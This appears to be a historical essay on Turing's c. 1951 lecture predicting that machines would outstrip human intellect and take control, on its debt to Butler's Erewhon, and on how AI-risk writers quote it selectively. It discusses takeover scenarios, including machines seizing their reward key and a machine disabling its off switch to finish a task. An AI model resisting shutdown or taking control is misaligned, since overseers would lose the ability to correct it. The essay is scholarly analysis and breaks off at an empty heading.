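# Turing's 1951 prediction that machines would outstrip human intellect and take control

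## The lecture and the argument of its closing passage

"Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory" is a short lecture that the British mathematician Alan Turing gave in Manchester in about 1951. Turing spends most of it describing a machine that would start out simple and grow intelligent through schooling, much as a child does. In the last paragraph, he assumes that such machines are possible, considers the consequences, and predicts that at some stage they would take control. Some people who worry about artificial intelligence treat that prediction as an early expert warning. Other readers think Turing was joking or making fun of somebody. The prediction is one sentence long, so any reasons for it have to come from the few lines before it or from the description of the machine in the rest of the lecture.

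### Turing and the Manchester computer

Turing (1912–1954) made his name in 1936 with a paper about an imaginary machine that could carry out any calculation someone can spell out in explicit steps. He spent the war breaking German ciphers at Bletchley Park and then designed a computer for the National Physical Laboratory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, he moved to Manchester University in 1948, and the Royal Society elected him a Fellow in 1951 for his 1936 work. He had published "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" in 1950, which introduced the imitation game, or Turing test, where a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

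The machine Turing described in the lecture existed only in theory, and the real computer at Manchester was very new. Its engineers had a small test machine running in June 1948 and a fuller prototype from April 1949 to August 1950 (Jones, 2004, *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*). A commercial successor, the Ferranti Mark 1, replaced the prototype in February 1951. Jack Copeland, the philosopher who edited *The Essential Turing* (2004), notes that the computers of the time were minuscule and that people had programmed them to do only the most straightforward tasks. Max Newman, Manchester's professor of mathematics, remarked in 1952 that it would take only an hour or two to write a routine that searched every line of play in chess to the end, but that the machine would take thousands of millions of years to produce a move. Turing had written a short program for the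 Manchester machine that he found more suggestive. It answered any number with another number, and he defied anyone to predict its replies.

### The occasion and the text

Turing gave the lecture to the '51 Society. Copeland describes this as a BBC Home Service discussion programme, made in the BBC's Manchester studio, in which a guest gave a talk and a panel then debated it. The regular panellists included Newman, the philosopher Michael Polanyi and the mathematician Peter Hilton. Copeland's source is an interview with Hilton in June 2001, fifty years later. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) also lists the talk as one of two that Turing gave on BBC radio in 1951, the other being "Can Digital Computers Think?" on 15 May.

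Other evidence fits less well. The archivists at King's College, Cambridge, catalogue their three typescripts of *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, held in two files, as a lecture and date them only to "c. 1951". They describe the script of *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (1952) as a broadcast discussion and give its transmission dates. Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges, in the Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *The Turing Test, 1950*, discusses Turing's two broadcasts and then mentions "another 1951 lecture". Turing's mother Sara, in the biographical chapter *Broadcasts and Intelligent Machinery*, calls the talk of 15 May her son's first broadcast and goes straight on to the discussion of January 1952. Jones (2016), in *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses*, lists the BBC's talks on computers and brains from 1946 to 1956, and includes those two programmes but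 not *Intelligent machinery*. Copeland himself once titled an edition of the three texts *A Lecture and Two Radio Broadcasts on Machine Intelligence by Alan Turing*, which suggests that he changed his mind after talking to Hilton.

None of this rules out a broadcast. Jones lists only programmes whose texts survive, and the records of the '51 Society are incomplete. An editor had to transcribe one edition, *National Superiority and Inferiority* (1958), from the recording because he could find no transcript in the BBC's written archives. That edition was a discussion on the BBC Home Service's North Region, so the society was certainly a radio series by 1958, and *The Essential Turing* prints the lecture with the BBC's permission. "Lecture" and "broadcast" are most likely two names for the same event, although none of these sources gives a transmission date. If Sara Turing was right about which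 broadcast came first, this one aired after the middle of May 1951.

Turing never published the text himself, but his mother included it in her 1959 biography of him, with some errors, according to Copeland. The journal *Philosophia Mathematica* printed it in 1996. Copeland published his own edition in a volume he dates to 1999 and reprinted it in *The Essential Turing*, now the usual source for quotations.

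The printed versions differ in one important sentence. Turing says that intellectuals would oppose the machines for fear of losing their jobs, but he thinks the fear is probably mistaken because they would have plenty to do. In the 1996 text, their remaining work is to try to keep their intelligence up to the machines' standard. The 2004 text adds "trying to understand what the machines were trying to say". Copeland found those words handwritten on a typist's copy, with a marginal note that they came from Turing's own typescript, so they are very probably his. The addition makes the picture a little stranger, because people would be struggling to understand machines as scholars struggle with a difficult author.

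### A machine that goes to school

Turing questions the common saying "You cannot make a machine to think for you." It seems true of ordinary machines, most of which do one job over and over. Computer experts defended a version of it on the radio that spring. The Cambridge mathematician Douglas Hartree told listeners on 5 May 1951, in a talk that Jones quotes, that a computer follows its instructions "literally and blindly and without thinking".

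Turing replies that a mathematical logician cannot leave the argument there. Logicians had shown that a machine could in theory check any proof in *Principia Mathematica*, the system in which Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead tried to derive mathematics from logic. It could also report whether a given formula was provable or disprovable, but it would run for ever if the formula was neither. Turing doesn't think this makes the machine very different from mathematicians, who had by then worked on Fermat's last theorem for hundreds of years without settling it.

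Turing gives more attention to an objection based on Gödel's theorem. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some statements, including some that a mathematician can see are true by reasoning from outside the system. Turing proved a related result about machines in 1936. The objection is that any machine, however it is built, will be unable to answer some questions that a mathematician could answer.

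Turing answers that the theorem applies to a machine that never asserts anything false, which must leave some truths unasserted. Mathematicians do sometimes assert false things, and Turing believes they could not find entirely new methods without this tendency. He adds that the most reliable people seldom find really new methods. If the machine is also allowed to make mistakes, the theorem no longer shows that it must fall short of a mathematician. He had made the same plea in an earlier talk, asking for "fair play" for the machine.

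Copeland notices that Turing goes straight from this reply to the subject of learning, and suggests that Turing thought learning was what finally defeated the objection. Each time a teacher supplies a better method, the machine in effect becomes a different machine, with a wider range of proofs. This helps less than it appears to, because the machine and its rule for changing itself together make up a single machine, and Gödel's theorem applies to that machine as before. The reply depends mostly on allowing the machine to make mistakes, and on whatever the teacher brings in from outside. Newman had told Polanyi at a Manchester seminar in October 1949 that logic could not settle whether machines could think, according to notes that survive as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*. He said that those who denied it were relying on a belief that a machine can do nothing radically new, and that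 this was a matter for experiment.

Turing claims only that machines could imitate the human mind very closely, mistakes included, and that their output would deserve about as much attention as a person's. He admits that he cannot state this claim exactly. A machine that printed every possible statement would eventually print every truth, but it would be worthless because it would print about as many falsehoods. He means a machine whose statements are true more often than not, and only its behaviour in actual circumstances could show that someone had built one.

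Turing says that one could build a machine elaborate enough to do well on any given range of tests, but it would give itself away by repeating the same mistakes, and no argument from outside could correct it. A machine that learned from experience would be more convincing, and it could begin quite simple. He warns that the builder could cheat by arranging the lessons so that they automatically assembled a structure planned in advance, which he considers almost as bad as hiding a man inside the machine.

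Turing's safeguard is to divide the work between two people. A highly competent schoolmaster teaches the machine but is not allowed detailed knowledge of its inner workings. A mechanic keeps it in running order but is not allowed to take part in the teaching. If the machine seems to have gone wrong, the mechanic may return it to an earlier state and ask the schoolmaster to repeat the lessons from that point. The machine has no hands or feet. It converses through a typewriter keyboard and mostly plays chess and Go, with perhaps some bridge. Turing would not impose this division of work while people were still experimenting, since its only purpose is to test the mechanic's honesty.

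The machine has a memory that lists, in order of time, everything anyone has said to it, everything it has said, and every move or card it has played. It also has what Turing calls "indexes of experiences", an idea that, according to Copeland, appears nowhere else in his writings. One index might list words alphabetically with the times of their use, and another might list patterns of stones on parts of a Go board. Later, the memory could include important parts of the machine's own past states, so that it began to remember its past thoughts, and features of the old indexes could suggest new indexes.

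To choose what to do next, the machine looks up the features of its present situation, finds what it did in similar situations, and checks whether the outcome was good or bad. These precedents will often conflict, and Turing proposes that at first the machine count votes. If the indexes turn up seven similar positions in a game of Go, and attacking worked in four and defending in the other three, the machine attacks. The rule is crude because it counts superficial and deep resemblances equally, but engineers sometimes solve problems with equally crude rules. At a very late stage, the machine would probably have studied the question for itself and found a more sophisticated rule.

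None of this works unless something marks an outcome as good. Turing gives the schoolmaster two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. He had considered such a system in a 1948 report, where pleasure tends to fix the machine's present character and pain tends to disrupt it. In the lecture he adds learning by association. Conditions that regularly accompany pleasure become desirable in themselves, and those that accompany pain become undesirable. Eventually an angry remark from the schoolmaster is enough, and he no longer needs the pain key.

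The last component is a tape of random 0s and 1s in equal quantities, which the machine consults to make choices, so two machines with identical schooling would develop differently. Turing had defended randomness in the 1950 paper by treating learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher. He argued that when there are very many acceptable answers, picking at random can work better than going through the possibilities in order, because an ordered search may begin with a long stretch that contains none.

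The tape also lets an experimenter interfere, and Turing works out how much the interference is worth. Suppose the experimenter overrides the tape at ten places and dictates the choice each time. An untouched machine has one chance in two of making the same choice at each place, so its chance of matching all ten is

(1/2)<sup>10</sup> = 1/1,024.

An experimenter who schooled 1,024 machines without interfering could expect one of them, on average, to make the same ten choices, and the chance of getting at least one is about 63%. Turing therefore estimates that about one machine in 1,024, or more, would develop as far as the one with the faked choices. He cautions that "degree of development" is a subjective idea and that the machine with the faked choices may also have been lucky in its other choices. The example seems to show that a little guidance gives the machine nothing that chance could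 not have given it. The guidance is modest only while the interventions are few, since with twenty dictated choices an average of only one machine in 1,048,576 would match them by chance.

### From intelligence to control

Here the technical part stops. Turing now supposes, "for the sake of argument", that people can build these machines. He expects great opposition to any attempt, on religious grounds (he mentions Galileo) and from the worried intellectuals. The prediction follows in a few lines, which come to this:

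1. People can build learning machines of the kind the lecture describes.
2. Once machine thinking has started, the machines will before long be more intelligent than people.
3. The machines will not die.
4. The machines will be able to converse with one another and so sharpen their wits.
5. Therefore, at some stage, we should expect the machines to take control.

Turing says the overtaking "seems probable". He states the next two claims without qualification and gives no date for the conclusion.

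The lecture's fullest argument is for the claim that people can build the machines. Turing only sketches such a machine, and he doubts whether anyone could strictly prove the claim. But he answers the best-known objection and explains how the machine would store its experience, make choices and improve, in enough detail to give critics a definite proposal to dispute.

Turing offers very little argument that machines would overtake human intellect. Up to this point the lecture has aimed at a machine that resembles the human mind, including its errors, and such a machine would not be cleverer than a human just because the resemblance was good. The design could support an argument, since the machine has a complete record of its past and late in its education revises its own rule for choosing. Getting better at choosing might therefore help it improve further. The statistician I. J. Good later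 based his "intelligence explosion" on a stronger step, in which machines design better machines. But Turing doesn't connect the revised rule with the overtaking, and he doesn't say how fast such a machine would run. Some of the design even suggests that it would improve slowly, since one human schoolmaster sets the lessons and judges the results.

Turing's claim that the machines would not die follows fairly easily from what he has described. If a mechanic can return a machine to an earlier state, a breakdown need not destroy what it has learned. Every child, by contrast, has to start learning from scratch, and in the 1948 report Turing estimated that people spend their first twenty years absorbing the techniques of others. But this kind of immortality depends on the mechanic, so as long as people do the repairs, they have some control over the machines.

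The idea that machines could converse is also easy to accept, since each of them reads and types. Turing's reason for thinking that conversation would sharpen their wits comes from the 1948 report too, where he argued that a man in isolation develops no intellectual power and that the whole human community carries out the search for new techniques. A community of machines could presumably carry out its own search. But Turing doesn't explain how two machines in conversation would know which of their new ideas were good. In the lecture, a person presses the keys for pleasure and pain. Turing's remarks on association suggest that a well-taught machine would have some standards of its own, and a game of chess has a winner without a person to judge it. On other subjects, the machines might sharpen their wits or might only confirm each other's errors.

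Even if Turing is right that machines will become much cleverer than any person, never die and keep improving in each other's company, it doesn't follow that they will take control. He writes "therefore" but gives no reason of his own why greater intelligence should bring power. For the manner of the takeover, he refers his audience to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). He also doesn't say what the machines would control, or whether they would seize control or be given it. The gap in the argument is wide because the lecture's machine cannot move, acts only by typing, and has pleasure and pain keys that other people operate.

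One way to fill the gap is to suppose that people hand over one decision after another because the machines decide better. The handwritten clause about intellectuals straining to understand the machines would fit this explanation, since people in it already treat the machines as authorities. Another is that the machines might want control and be clever enough to persuade people to give it to them. That would need an account of what they want, and Turing gives hardly any. He remarks that his machine has no need to eat and no desire to smoke. The only things it finds desirable are the pleasure key and whatever the schoolmaster's lessons have taught it to associate with pleasure. Such a machine might conceivably try to get hold of the key, but Turing doesn't raise the possibility.

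## What Turing meant: his other statements, his source and his readers

In the closing passage, Turing says only that the machines would take control "in the way that is mentioned in" Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. What Turing meant therefore depends partly on what happens in the novel and on how seriously he took it.

### How Butler's machines take control

Butler had the idea as a young sheep farmer in New Zealand. On 13 June 1863 a Christchurch newspaper, *The Press*, printed his letter "Darwin among the Machines", signed "Cellarius". In it, Cellarius extends to machinery the theory that Charles Darwin had published in *On the Origin of Species* less than four years earlier. He argues that humanity is making its own successor, because machines are developing much faster than animals ever did and people work hard to improve them. He predicts that people will eventually be to machines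 what horses and dogs are to people. He expects the machines to treat people decently, because they will still need someone to look after them, but he calls for war to the death against them anyway.

Butler expanded the letter into three chapters of *Erewhon* called The Book of the Machines. The narrator finds a country whose people destroyed most of their machinery long ago, and he translates the treatise that persuaded them to do so. Its author argues that machines, which now have hardly any consciousness, could evolve minds as living things did. The author also argues that machines could reproduce with human help, just as red clover relies on the bumblebee.

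The treatise's account of how machines gain control barely depends on their being able to think. It argues that most people would die if the machines vanished, and that a great many already spend their lives tending them. Anyone who neglects his machines or uses inferior ones suffers for it, so everyone has a reason to help develop the next generation of machines. The author writes of the machines that "they serve that they may rule". People's bondage arrives "noiselessly", and so gradually that they never feel insulted enough to fight it.

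Butler's account partly fills the gap in Turing's argument between greater intelligence and control. A machine that can only type could gain control by Butler's route without wanting power, because the people around it would do everything else. But Butler's machines gain control by being useful, which even a steam engine could do, whereas Turing's "therefore" follows a claim about intelligence. The two arguments fit together only if people find cleverer machines harder to do without, which is plausible but not something Turing says.

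*Erewhon* is also a satire, which makes the reference harder to interpret. Its people scrap everything invented in the previous 271 years, a cutoff they choose after years of arguing over whether to keep a kind of mangle. Early reviewers thought Butler was making fun of Darwin. He denied it in the preface to the second edition, and told Darwin privately that his target was Joseph Butler's theological work *The Analogy of Religion* (1736) and its misuse of analogy. Yet Samuel Butler took the idea of living machines seriously enough to return to it in *Unconscious Memory* (1880), which Gonçalves quotes at length. There he asks why machines should not become complicated enough for people to call them living.

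Turing knew the book. His mother wrote that he was particularly fond of it in his late teens, and that it "possibly" set him thinking about building an intelligent machine. He listed The Book of the Machines in the bibliography of his 1950 paper. Nicholas Furbank, one of his closest friends, published a study of Butler in 1948, the year he and Turing met.

### Turing's other statements, 1947 to 1952

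Turing had discussed machines replacing people years before his 1951 prediction. On 20 February 1947 he told the London Mathematical Society about the computer he was designing at the National Physical Laboratory. He divided the people who would work with it into masters, who would plan its programs, and servants, who would feed it with cards. He expected the machine to take over the work of both in time. The masters could be replaced because once a technique becomes routine, someone can write instructions for the computer to carry it out alone. Turing saw "a very real danger" that the masters would refuse to let this happen and would surround their work with mystery and "well chosen gibberish".

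Turing wanted to provoke particular people. Gonçalves recounts that the previous November, Douglas Hartree and the laboratory's director, Charles Darwin (a grandson of the naturalist), had written to *The Times* to calm a fuss about "electronic brains". Darwin assured readers that the machines would increase the need for thought. Hodges takes Turing's remark about gibberish as a reply to Darwin.

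In the 1948 report, Turing lists objections to the idea of intelligent machinery and calls the first two "purely emotional". One is an unwillingness to admit that mankind could have rivals in intellectual power, which he finds as much among intellectuals, who have more to lose, as among other people. The other is a religious feeling that building such machines is a "Promethean irreverence". He doesn't think either objection needs refuting, and suggests that producing the machines would probably have some effect on them. He says everyone who admits that such rivals are possible agrees that their existence would be "very disagreeable", and compares this to another animal species superseding us, a theoretical possibility he calls "indisputable".

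The public argument began in June 1949. Geoffrey Jefferson, professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, said in a lecture that no machine could equal the brain until it wrote a sonnet or composed a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it felt. When a reporter from *The Times* asked for a reply, Turing said that the Manchester machine was "only a foretaste of what is to come", and that he saw no reason why machines should not enter any field of the intellect and eventually compete on equal terms. He did not rule out even sonnets, though he thought the comparison a little unfair because a machine's sonnet would be "better appreciated by another machine".

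People disagreed immediately about how to take this. The *British Medical Journal* thought that Turing probably "did not mean this to be taken too seriously". Dom Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk, took it very seriously. In a letter to *The Times* he urged responsible scientists to dissociate themselves from Turing, and warned that people might have to guard themselves against hostile machines, "like Butler's Erewhonians". The letter appeared about two years before the lecture, so Turing may have been answering Trethowan when he cited the novel *Erewhon*, or may simply have remembered a favourite book.

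In the 1950 paper, Turing turns the first emotional objection into one he calls "heads in the sand". The objector finds the consequences of thinking machines too dreadful, and so hopes and believes that machines cannot think. Turing traces this to a wish to keep humanity's "commanding position", and again expects it to be strongest in intellectuals, who value thinking most. He says the objection calls for consolation more than refutation, and suggests that people might look for consolation in the transmigration of souls.

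Turing jokes and forecasts in the same paragraph of his May 1951 broadcast. He says many people oppose the idea of a thinking machine simply because they do not like it, and he can see why. Such a machine might turn out cleverer than people, "and then where should we be?" Cutting off its electricity at well-chosen times might keep it subservient, but people would still, "as a species, feel greatly humbled". The pig or the rat might supersede us too, he says, but we have stopped worrying because we have lived with them so long without their growing much cleverer. The new danger is "much closer", and if it comes at all, it will almost certainly come within the next millennium. He calls it "remote but not astronomically remote" and says that it can certainly give us anxiety. He declines to comfort the audience, as speakers on the subject usually did, by naming some human trait that no machine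 could imitate.

Turing was saying similar things in private. At about this time he wrote to the computer pioneer Beatrice Worsley that any attempt to draw a sharp line between what machines and brains can do would fail. He was less sure that anyone would build a thinking machine, because it might need more storage than people would ever have, or they might never find the right program. A successful machine would not be a man, he wrote, but "another species of the thinking genus". Gonçalves published this part of the letter in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024). It is useful evidence because Turing had no public audience to tease in a technical correspondence.

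The BBC discussion of January 1952 adds to the lecture's reasons why machines might pull ahead. Turing hopes for "a sort of snowball effect", in which a machine that learns one thing will probably also learn to learn more efficiently. His own experiments had not reached that point. He admits that his machine learnt so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching, and when Jefferson asks whether Turing or the machine was learning, Turing supposes that both were.

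The philosopher Richard Braithwaite, who chaired the discussion, thought a machine would need something like appetites to learn from experience in general. He imagined it going to bed with a neurosis to escape a hostile environment. Turing answered that he did not plan to teach a machine to throw "temperamental scenes". He said some such effects would probably arise as a by-product of genuine teaching, and that people would be more interested in curbing them than encouraging them. This is the closest he comes in these texts to describing a machine with wishes that its teachers did not intend.

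Early in the discussion, Newman said it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance in Turing's test with no questions barred. "Oh yes, at least 100 years, I should say," Turing replied. The printed text comes from a script that nobody had checked against the broadcast, and all four speakers changed their lines before it aired. But in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, Diane Proudfoot reports that the BBC kept the final version, and she presents the estimate as what Turing said on air.

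Turing's dates refer to different events, and writers easily confuse them:

| Source | Event | Turing's date |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 paper | After five minutes, an average questioner has at most a 70% chance of telling machine from human | In about fifty years |
| May 1951 broadcast | It is extremely difficult to guess whether typed answers come from a man or a machine | Probably by the end of the century |
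| May 1951 broadcast | Machines supersede people in intelligence | If at all, almost certainly within the next millennium |
| The lecture | Machines outstrip people | Not long after machine thinking starts |
| The lecture | Machines take control | "At some stage" |
| January 1952 discussion | A machine stands a chance in the test with no questions barred | At least 100 years |

The forecast for the end of the century and the estimate of at least 100 years are hard to reconcile unless the second test is much stricter. Turing may also have grown more cautious in the eight months between them. "Remote" conflicts less with the lecture's "would not take long", because in the lecture Turing counts from the start of machine thinking and doesn't say when that will be.

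### Joke, satire or forecast

Turing's friends remembered him mixing joking with earnestness. Denis Williams, a fellow mathematician at King's College, said that Turing liked to work out fantastic projects in mock-serious detail, such as a scheme for faking prehistoric cave paintings. Copeland quotes Robin Gandy, Turing's student and friend, who remembered him reading parts of the 1950 paper aloud, "always with a smile, sometimes with a giggle". A machine takeover borrowed from a comic novel could easily be another of his mock-serious projects.

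Proudfoot, a philosopher at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, makes the fullest case that Turing meant his prediction as mockery. Her *Mocking AI Panic* (2015) describes 1940s newspapers that warned of "the monster in control" and of people reduced to "degenerate serfs". She thinks Turing answered this panic with "gentle mockery", though she finds "a serious edge" to it and says he seemed almost to welcome the humbling of the human race. In a 2018 post for Oxford University Press, *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence*, she argues that he satirised utopians as well as dystopians and cited *Erewhon* to signal irony. The press was as lurid as she says, and Turing's remark about the pig and the rat is funny.

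Her quotations are less convincing in context. The 2015 article takes the phrase "within the next millennium" from the May 1951 broadcast and attaches it to the lecture's sentence about control, which has no date. The 2018 post treats the reference to *Erewhon* as a signal that the line about the pig and the rat is ironic, but the reference and the line come from different talks. Both pieces also separate that line from what follows it, where Turing says that the danger from machines is much closer. He had also used the comparison with another species in the 1948 report, without the pig or the rat, to make the plain point that nothing guarantees our position. Proudfoot ends the post by saying there is no reason to doubt Turing's predictions, including his word "remote". If "remote" is a sober forecast, "not astronomically remote" should be one too, since it completes the same sentence.

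Copeland is less dismissive than he can sound when quoted. Introducing the lecture, he calls its vision of the future "now hackneyed" and adds, "No doubt this is comic-strip stuff." In his next sentence, which begins with "Nevertheless", he says that these images reveal Turing's "profound grasp" of what a universal machine, one computer that can imitate any other, might do. Gonçalves stops the quotation before that sentence and concludes that Copeland was treating the remarks as childish comedy. Copeland seems to have meant that the picture had become a cliché by 2004, which is little evidence of what Turing intended in 1951.

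Gonçalves himself reads the prediction as satire, which he defines as irony with a point. In his view, its target was intellectuals who cling to power, and Turing did believe that the machines were possible. Much of the record supports this reading. The masters with their gibberish, the intellectuals with more to lose and the lecture's worried intellectuals are recognisably the same people. The reading also explains why Turing, who was so fond of jokes, kept repeating this one for five years to audiences who disliked it.

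Gonçalves goes further and argues that Turing hoped learning machines, each taught by an individual owner, would help distribute power in society. The evidence is thin. It includes a remark Newman remembered, about proud owners who would one day repeat the funny things their machines had said that morning. Turing doesn't say in any of these statements that machines would make power more equal, and it is hard to see how machines taking control would do so. In Butler's version, the first people to serve the machines are stokers rather than professors. In the May 1951 broadcast, Turing also speaks of humbling us "as a species", which includes more people than just intellectuals.

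Hodges's biography contains material for almost any of these readings. He accepts Jefferson's description of Turing as "a sort of scientific Shelley", after the radical poet Percy Shelley, but thinks an English sense of humour muted the radicalism. He also sees "a Frankenstein" in Turing, with "the proud irresponsibility of pure science". Gonçalves objects to the Frankenstein comparison because Frankenstein abandoned his creature, while Turing thought mostly about how to educate his. These judgements of character don't settle whether Turing meant a particular sentence, since an irresponsible scientist and a romantic rebel could both have expected machines to take control.

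In the closing passage, Turing was forecasting something he thought many people would hate, and he did not obviously hate it himself. People who read the passage as a warning can point to the words "danger" and "anxiety" in the May 1951 broadcast, but a warning normally asks people to do something, and Turing never suggested stopping the work or guarding against the machines. He ended the 1950 paper by hoping that machines would eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields. The danger that worried him in 1947 was that experts would obstruct the machines.

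His jokes about people's fears are poor evidence that he disbelieved the forecast. A fear can be funny because it is groundless, or because the frightened person is responding foolishly to a real prospect. Turing's jokes are mostly of the second kind. Burying one's head in the sand is foolish because the danger is still there, and the intellectuals he mocked in 1947 would have had no need of gibberish if machines could never do their jobs. In February 1952, facing prosecution for his relationship with a man, he wrote to a friend that he feared people would use a syllogism against him: Turing believes machines think, Turing lies with men, therefore machines do not think. He was joking, but he was also afraid that his disgrace would discredit a belief he held.

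This evidence is strongest for his belief that machines could think and might surpass us. It is weaker for the prediction that they would take control, because none of his other statements goes quite that far. The closest are his 1947 remark that the computer would take over the work of both masters and servants, and his doubt in the May 1951 broadcast about whether we could keep machines subservient. If he exaggerated for effect anywhere in the closing passage, it was probably in the last sentence, where he relies on a novelist for the details.

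## How writers on AI risk have quoted the lecture

Writers on AI risk usually leave out Turing's reference to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* when they quote the lecture's closing passage. Turing makes six points there: intellectuals will fear for their jobs, the machines will outstrip us, they will not die, they will converse with each other, they will take control, and they will do so in the way *Erewhon* describes. The most common quotation includes only the claims that the machines will outstrip us and take control.

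### What they keep and what they cut

Luke Muehlhauser (2012), who was then running the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organization, used that short version in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, in a timeline of early ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe. His entry for 1951 has the heading "Potentially rapid transition from machine intelligence to machine takeover", which combines two claims with different timing. Turing thought the machines would outstrip people soon after they started to think, but he expected them to take control only "at some stage", which would allow for a century in which very clever machines still obeyed people.

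*Provably safe systems* (2023), by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, opens with the same two statements. Tegmark and Omohundro want powerful AI to run only on hardware that first checks a mathematical proof that the AI is safe. Muehlhauser marked his cut with an ellipsis, but they print the two sentences as if Turing had said one straight after the other. They also drop Turing's opening words, "it seems probable that". They then ask whether he was right that we "now" have to expect the machines to take control, although he gave no date for his prediction.

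Omitting the sentence also makes greater intelligence look like Turing's only reason for expecting machines to take control. In the lecture, his "therefore" comes just after he says that the machines would not die and would sharpen their wits in conversation. The shortened version places it directly after the claim that they would outstrip us.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, quotes the whole passage except the part about intellectuals. The quotation comes soon after a discussion of *Erewhon*, in which Russell remarks that Butler seems to be of two minds about machines. In *If We Succeed* (2022), an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he quotes only the usual two statements, that machines would outstrip us and that they would take control. He uses them to show that a founder of computer science had asked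 what would happen if AI research succeeded, a question Russell thinks the field has neglected.

In the essay, Russell also says he believes Turing had in mind machines that take control because they are pursuing fixed objectives that people gave them and that conflict with human benefit. The lecture doesn't support this. Turing's learning machine has no such fixed objective, because it comes to like and dislike whatever has accompanied the schoolmaster's rewards and punishments. It could acquire bad aims this way, but Turing doesn't say that it would, or that bad aims would lead to a takeover. In the abstract of a talk, *How Not to Destroy the World with AI*, Russell says that Turing was right to express concern but wrong to think doom inevitable. "Doom" is Russell's word, though Turing did tell his audience to expect the machines to take control.

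*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which discusses how states might compete over and control advanced AI, quotes only Turing's words about machines outstripping human intellect, and uses them to introduce I. J. Good. A different abridgement circulates online. It keeps Turing's remarks about machines not dying, talking to each other and taking control, along with the reference to *Erewhon*, but omits his remarks about machines outstripping people and about intellectuals. Anyone who uses it therefore has to explain separately that the machines have become cleverer than people.

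| Source | Intellectuals | Outstripping | Not dying | Conversing | Control | *Erewhon* | What the quotation supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muehlhauser | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | Takeover could follow machine intelligence rapidly |
| Russell, *Human Compatible* | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Turing considered AI's long-term future and knew Butler |
| Russell, *If We Succeed* | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | A founder of the field asked what success would bring |
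| Tegmark and Omohundro | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | AI safety is urgent |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | – | Yes | – | – | – | – | AI might improve itself very fast |

None of these writers quotes Turing's remark about intellectuals, on which Gonçalves bases much of his satirical reading. Most also cut the reference to *Erewhon*, which Proudfoot takes as a signal of irony. They were probably saving space, but someone who knows only the short quotation cannot tell from it that Turing might have been joking. Turing's other statements can also lead readers to a different warning. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) draws on his remark about masters and servants and interprets his vision as a warning against humanity's own dominance over nature.

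### Mixing up the lecture and the broadcast

An article in *Prospect* magazine quotes Turing's question "and then where should we be?" between two lines of the lecture. The question comes from the May 1951 broadcast, but the article dates all three lines to the time of the 1950 paper. Its author wonders whether Turing was expressing a fear at all. Proudfoot similarly combined lines from the two talks.

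In *Human Compatible*, Russell clearly distinguishes Turing's lecture from his broadcast, but his cuts to the broadcast are more troublesome. They remove the joke about the pig and the rat and Turing's estimate that the danger was "remote but not astronomically remote", leaving only a "new danger" that can give us anxiety. Later in the chapter, Russell applies the phrase about anxiety to a machine whose intelligence increases sharply within days or weeks, a far more immediate danger than the remote one Turing described.

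Russell also describes switching off the power at strategic moments as the solution Turing suggested, and then explains why it might fail. A machine told to fetch coffee can't do so if someone switches it off, so a sufficiently intelligent one has a reason to disable the switch. The argument is good, but Turing mentioned switching off the power to say that people would feel humbled even if it worked, not to offer a solution.

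### Whether Turing was early

Turing's reference to Butler shows that he was not the first to predict that machines would take over. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018) reviews 150 years of writing about evolving machines and identifies the fear that they would displace humanity as the most prominent theme. Russell found an example earlier than Butler. In 1847 Richard Thornton, editor of the religious journal *Primitive Expounder*, attacked mechanical calculators and asked whether perfected machines might find a way to remedy their own defects and then produce ideas beyond human understanding.

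By 1951, fiction had already explored many of the other ideas. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), robots kill all but one human, and in a 1935 story by John W. Campbell, a machine is assigned to design a better machine. In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), which Muehlhauser includes in his timeline, robots follow an order to protect people from harm so thoroughly that they interfere in every part of life and lobotomise those who resist.

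Turing differed from these writers in having helped to invent the computer and in describing how a machine might learn. But other scientists were speculating too, and some went further. In 1948 the mathematician John von Neumann argued that machines below a certain threshold of complexity can only build machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can copy themselves or even build something more capable. In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, which Muehlhauser also quotes, von Neumann said that the process above the threshold could become "explosive". This gives a reason for rapid improvement that Turing's lecture lacks, although in the quoted passages von Neumann doesn't discuss what would happen to people.

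Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, was more worried about how people would use the machines. *The history of digital ethics* (2025) quotes his 1948 prediction that the new machines would have unheard-of importance "for good and for evil". In 1950 he warned that machines, though helpless by themselves, might let one group of people increase its control over the rest. Turing's closing passage doesn't mention this possibility, in which most people would lose control to other people rather than to machines.

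By 1960, as Russell tells the story, Wiener had also recognized that nobody can state human purposes correctly and completely. A machine may therefore do exactly what someone asked and still produce a disaster. Wiener illustrated this with Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, who orders a broom to fetch water but doesn't say how much and can't make it stop. In 1964 he added that mistaken purposes had done relatively little harm in the past because people lacked the technical power to carry them out fully. The future that Russell's 2022 essay attributes to Turing is much closer to Wiener's argument than to anything in the lecture.

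Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* calls Wiener the original alarmist. He deserves the label more than Turing does, since he was plainly trying to warn people, but neither man was the first to predict that machines would rule.

### Good's explosion and the power switch

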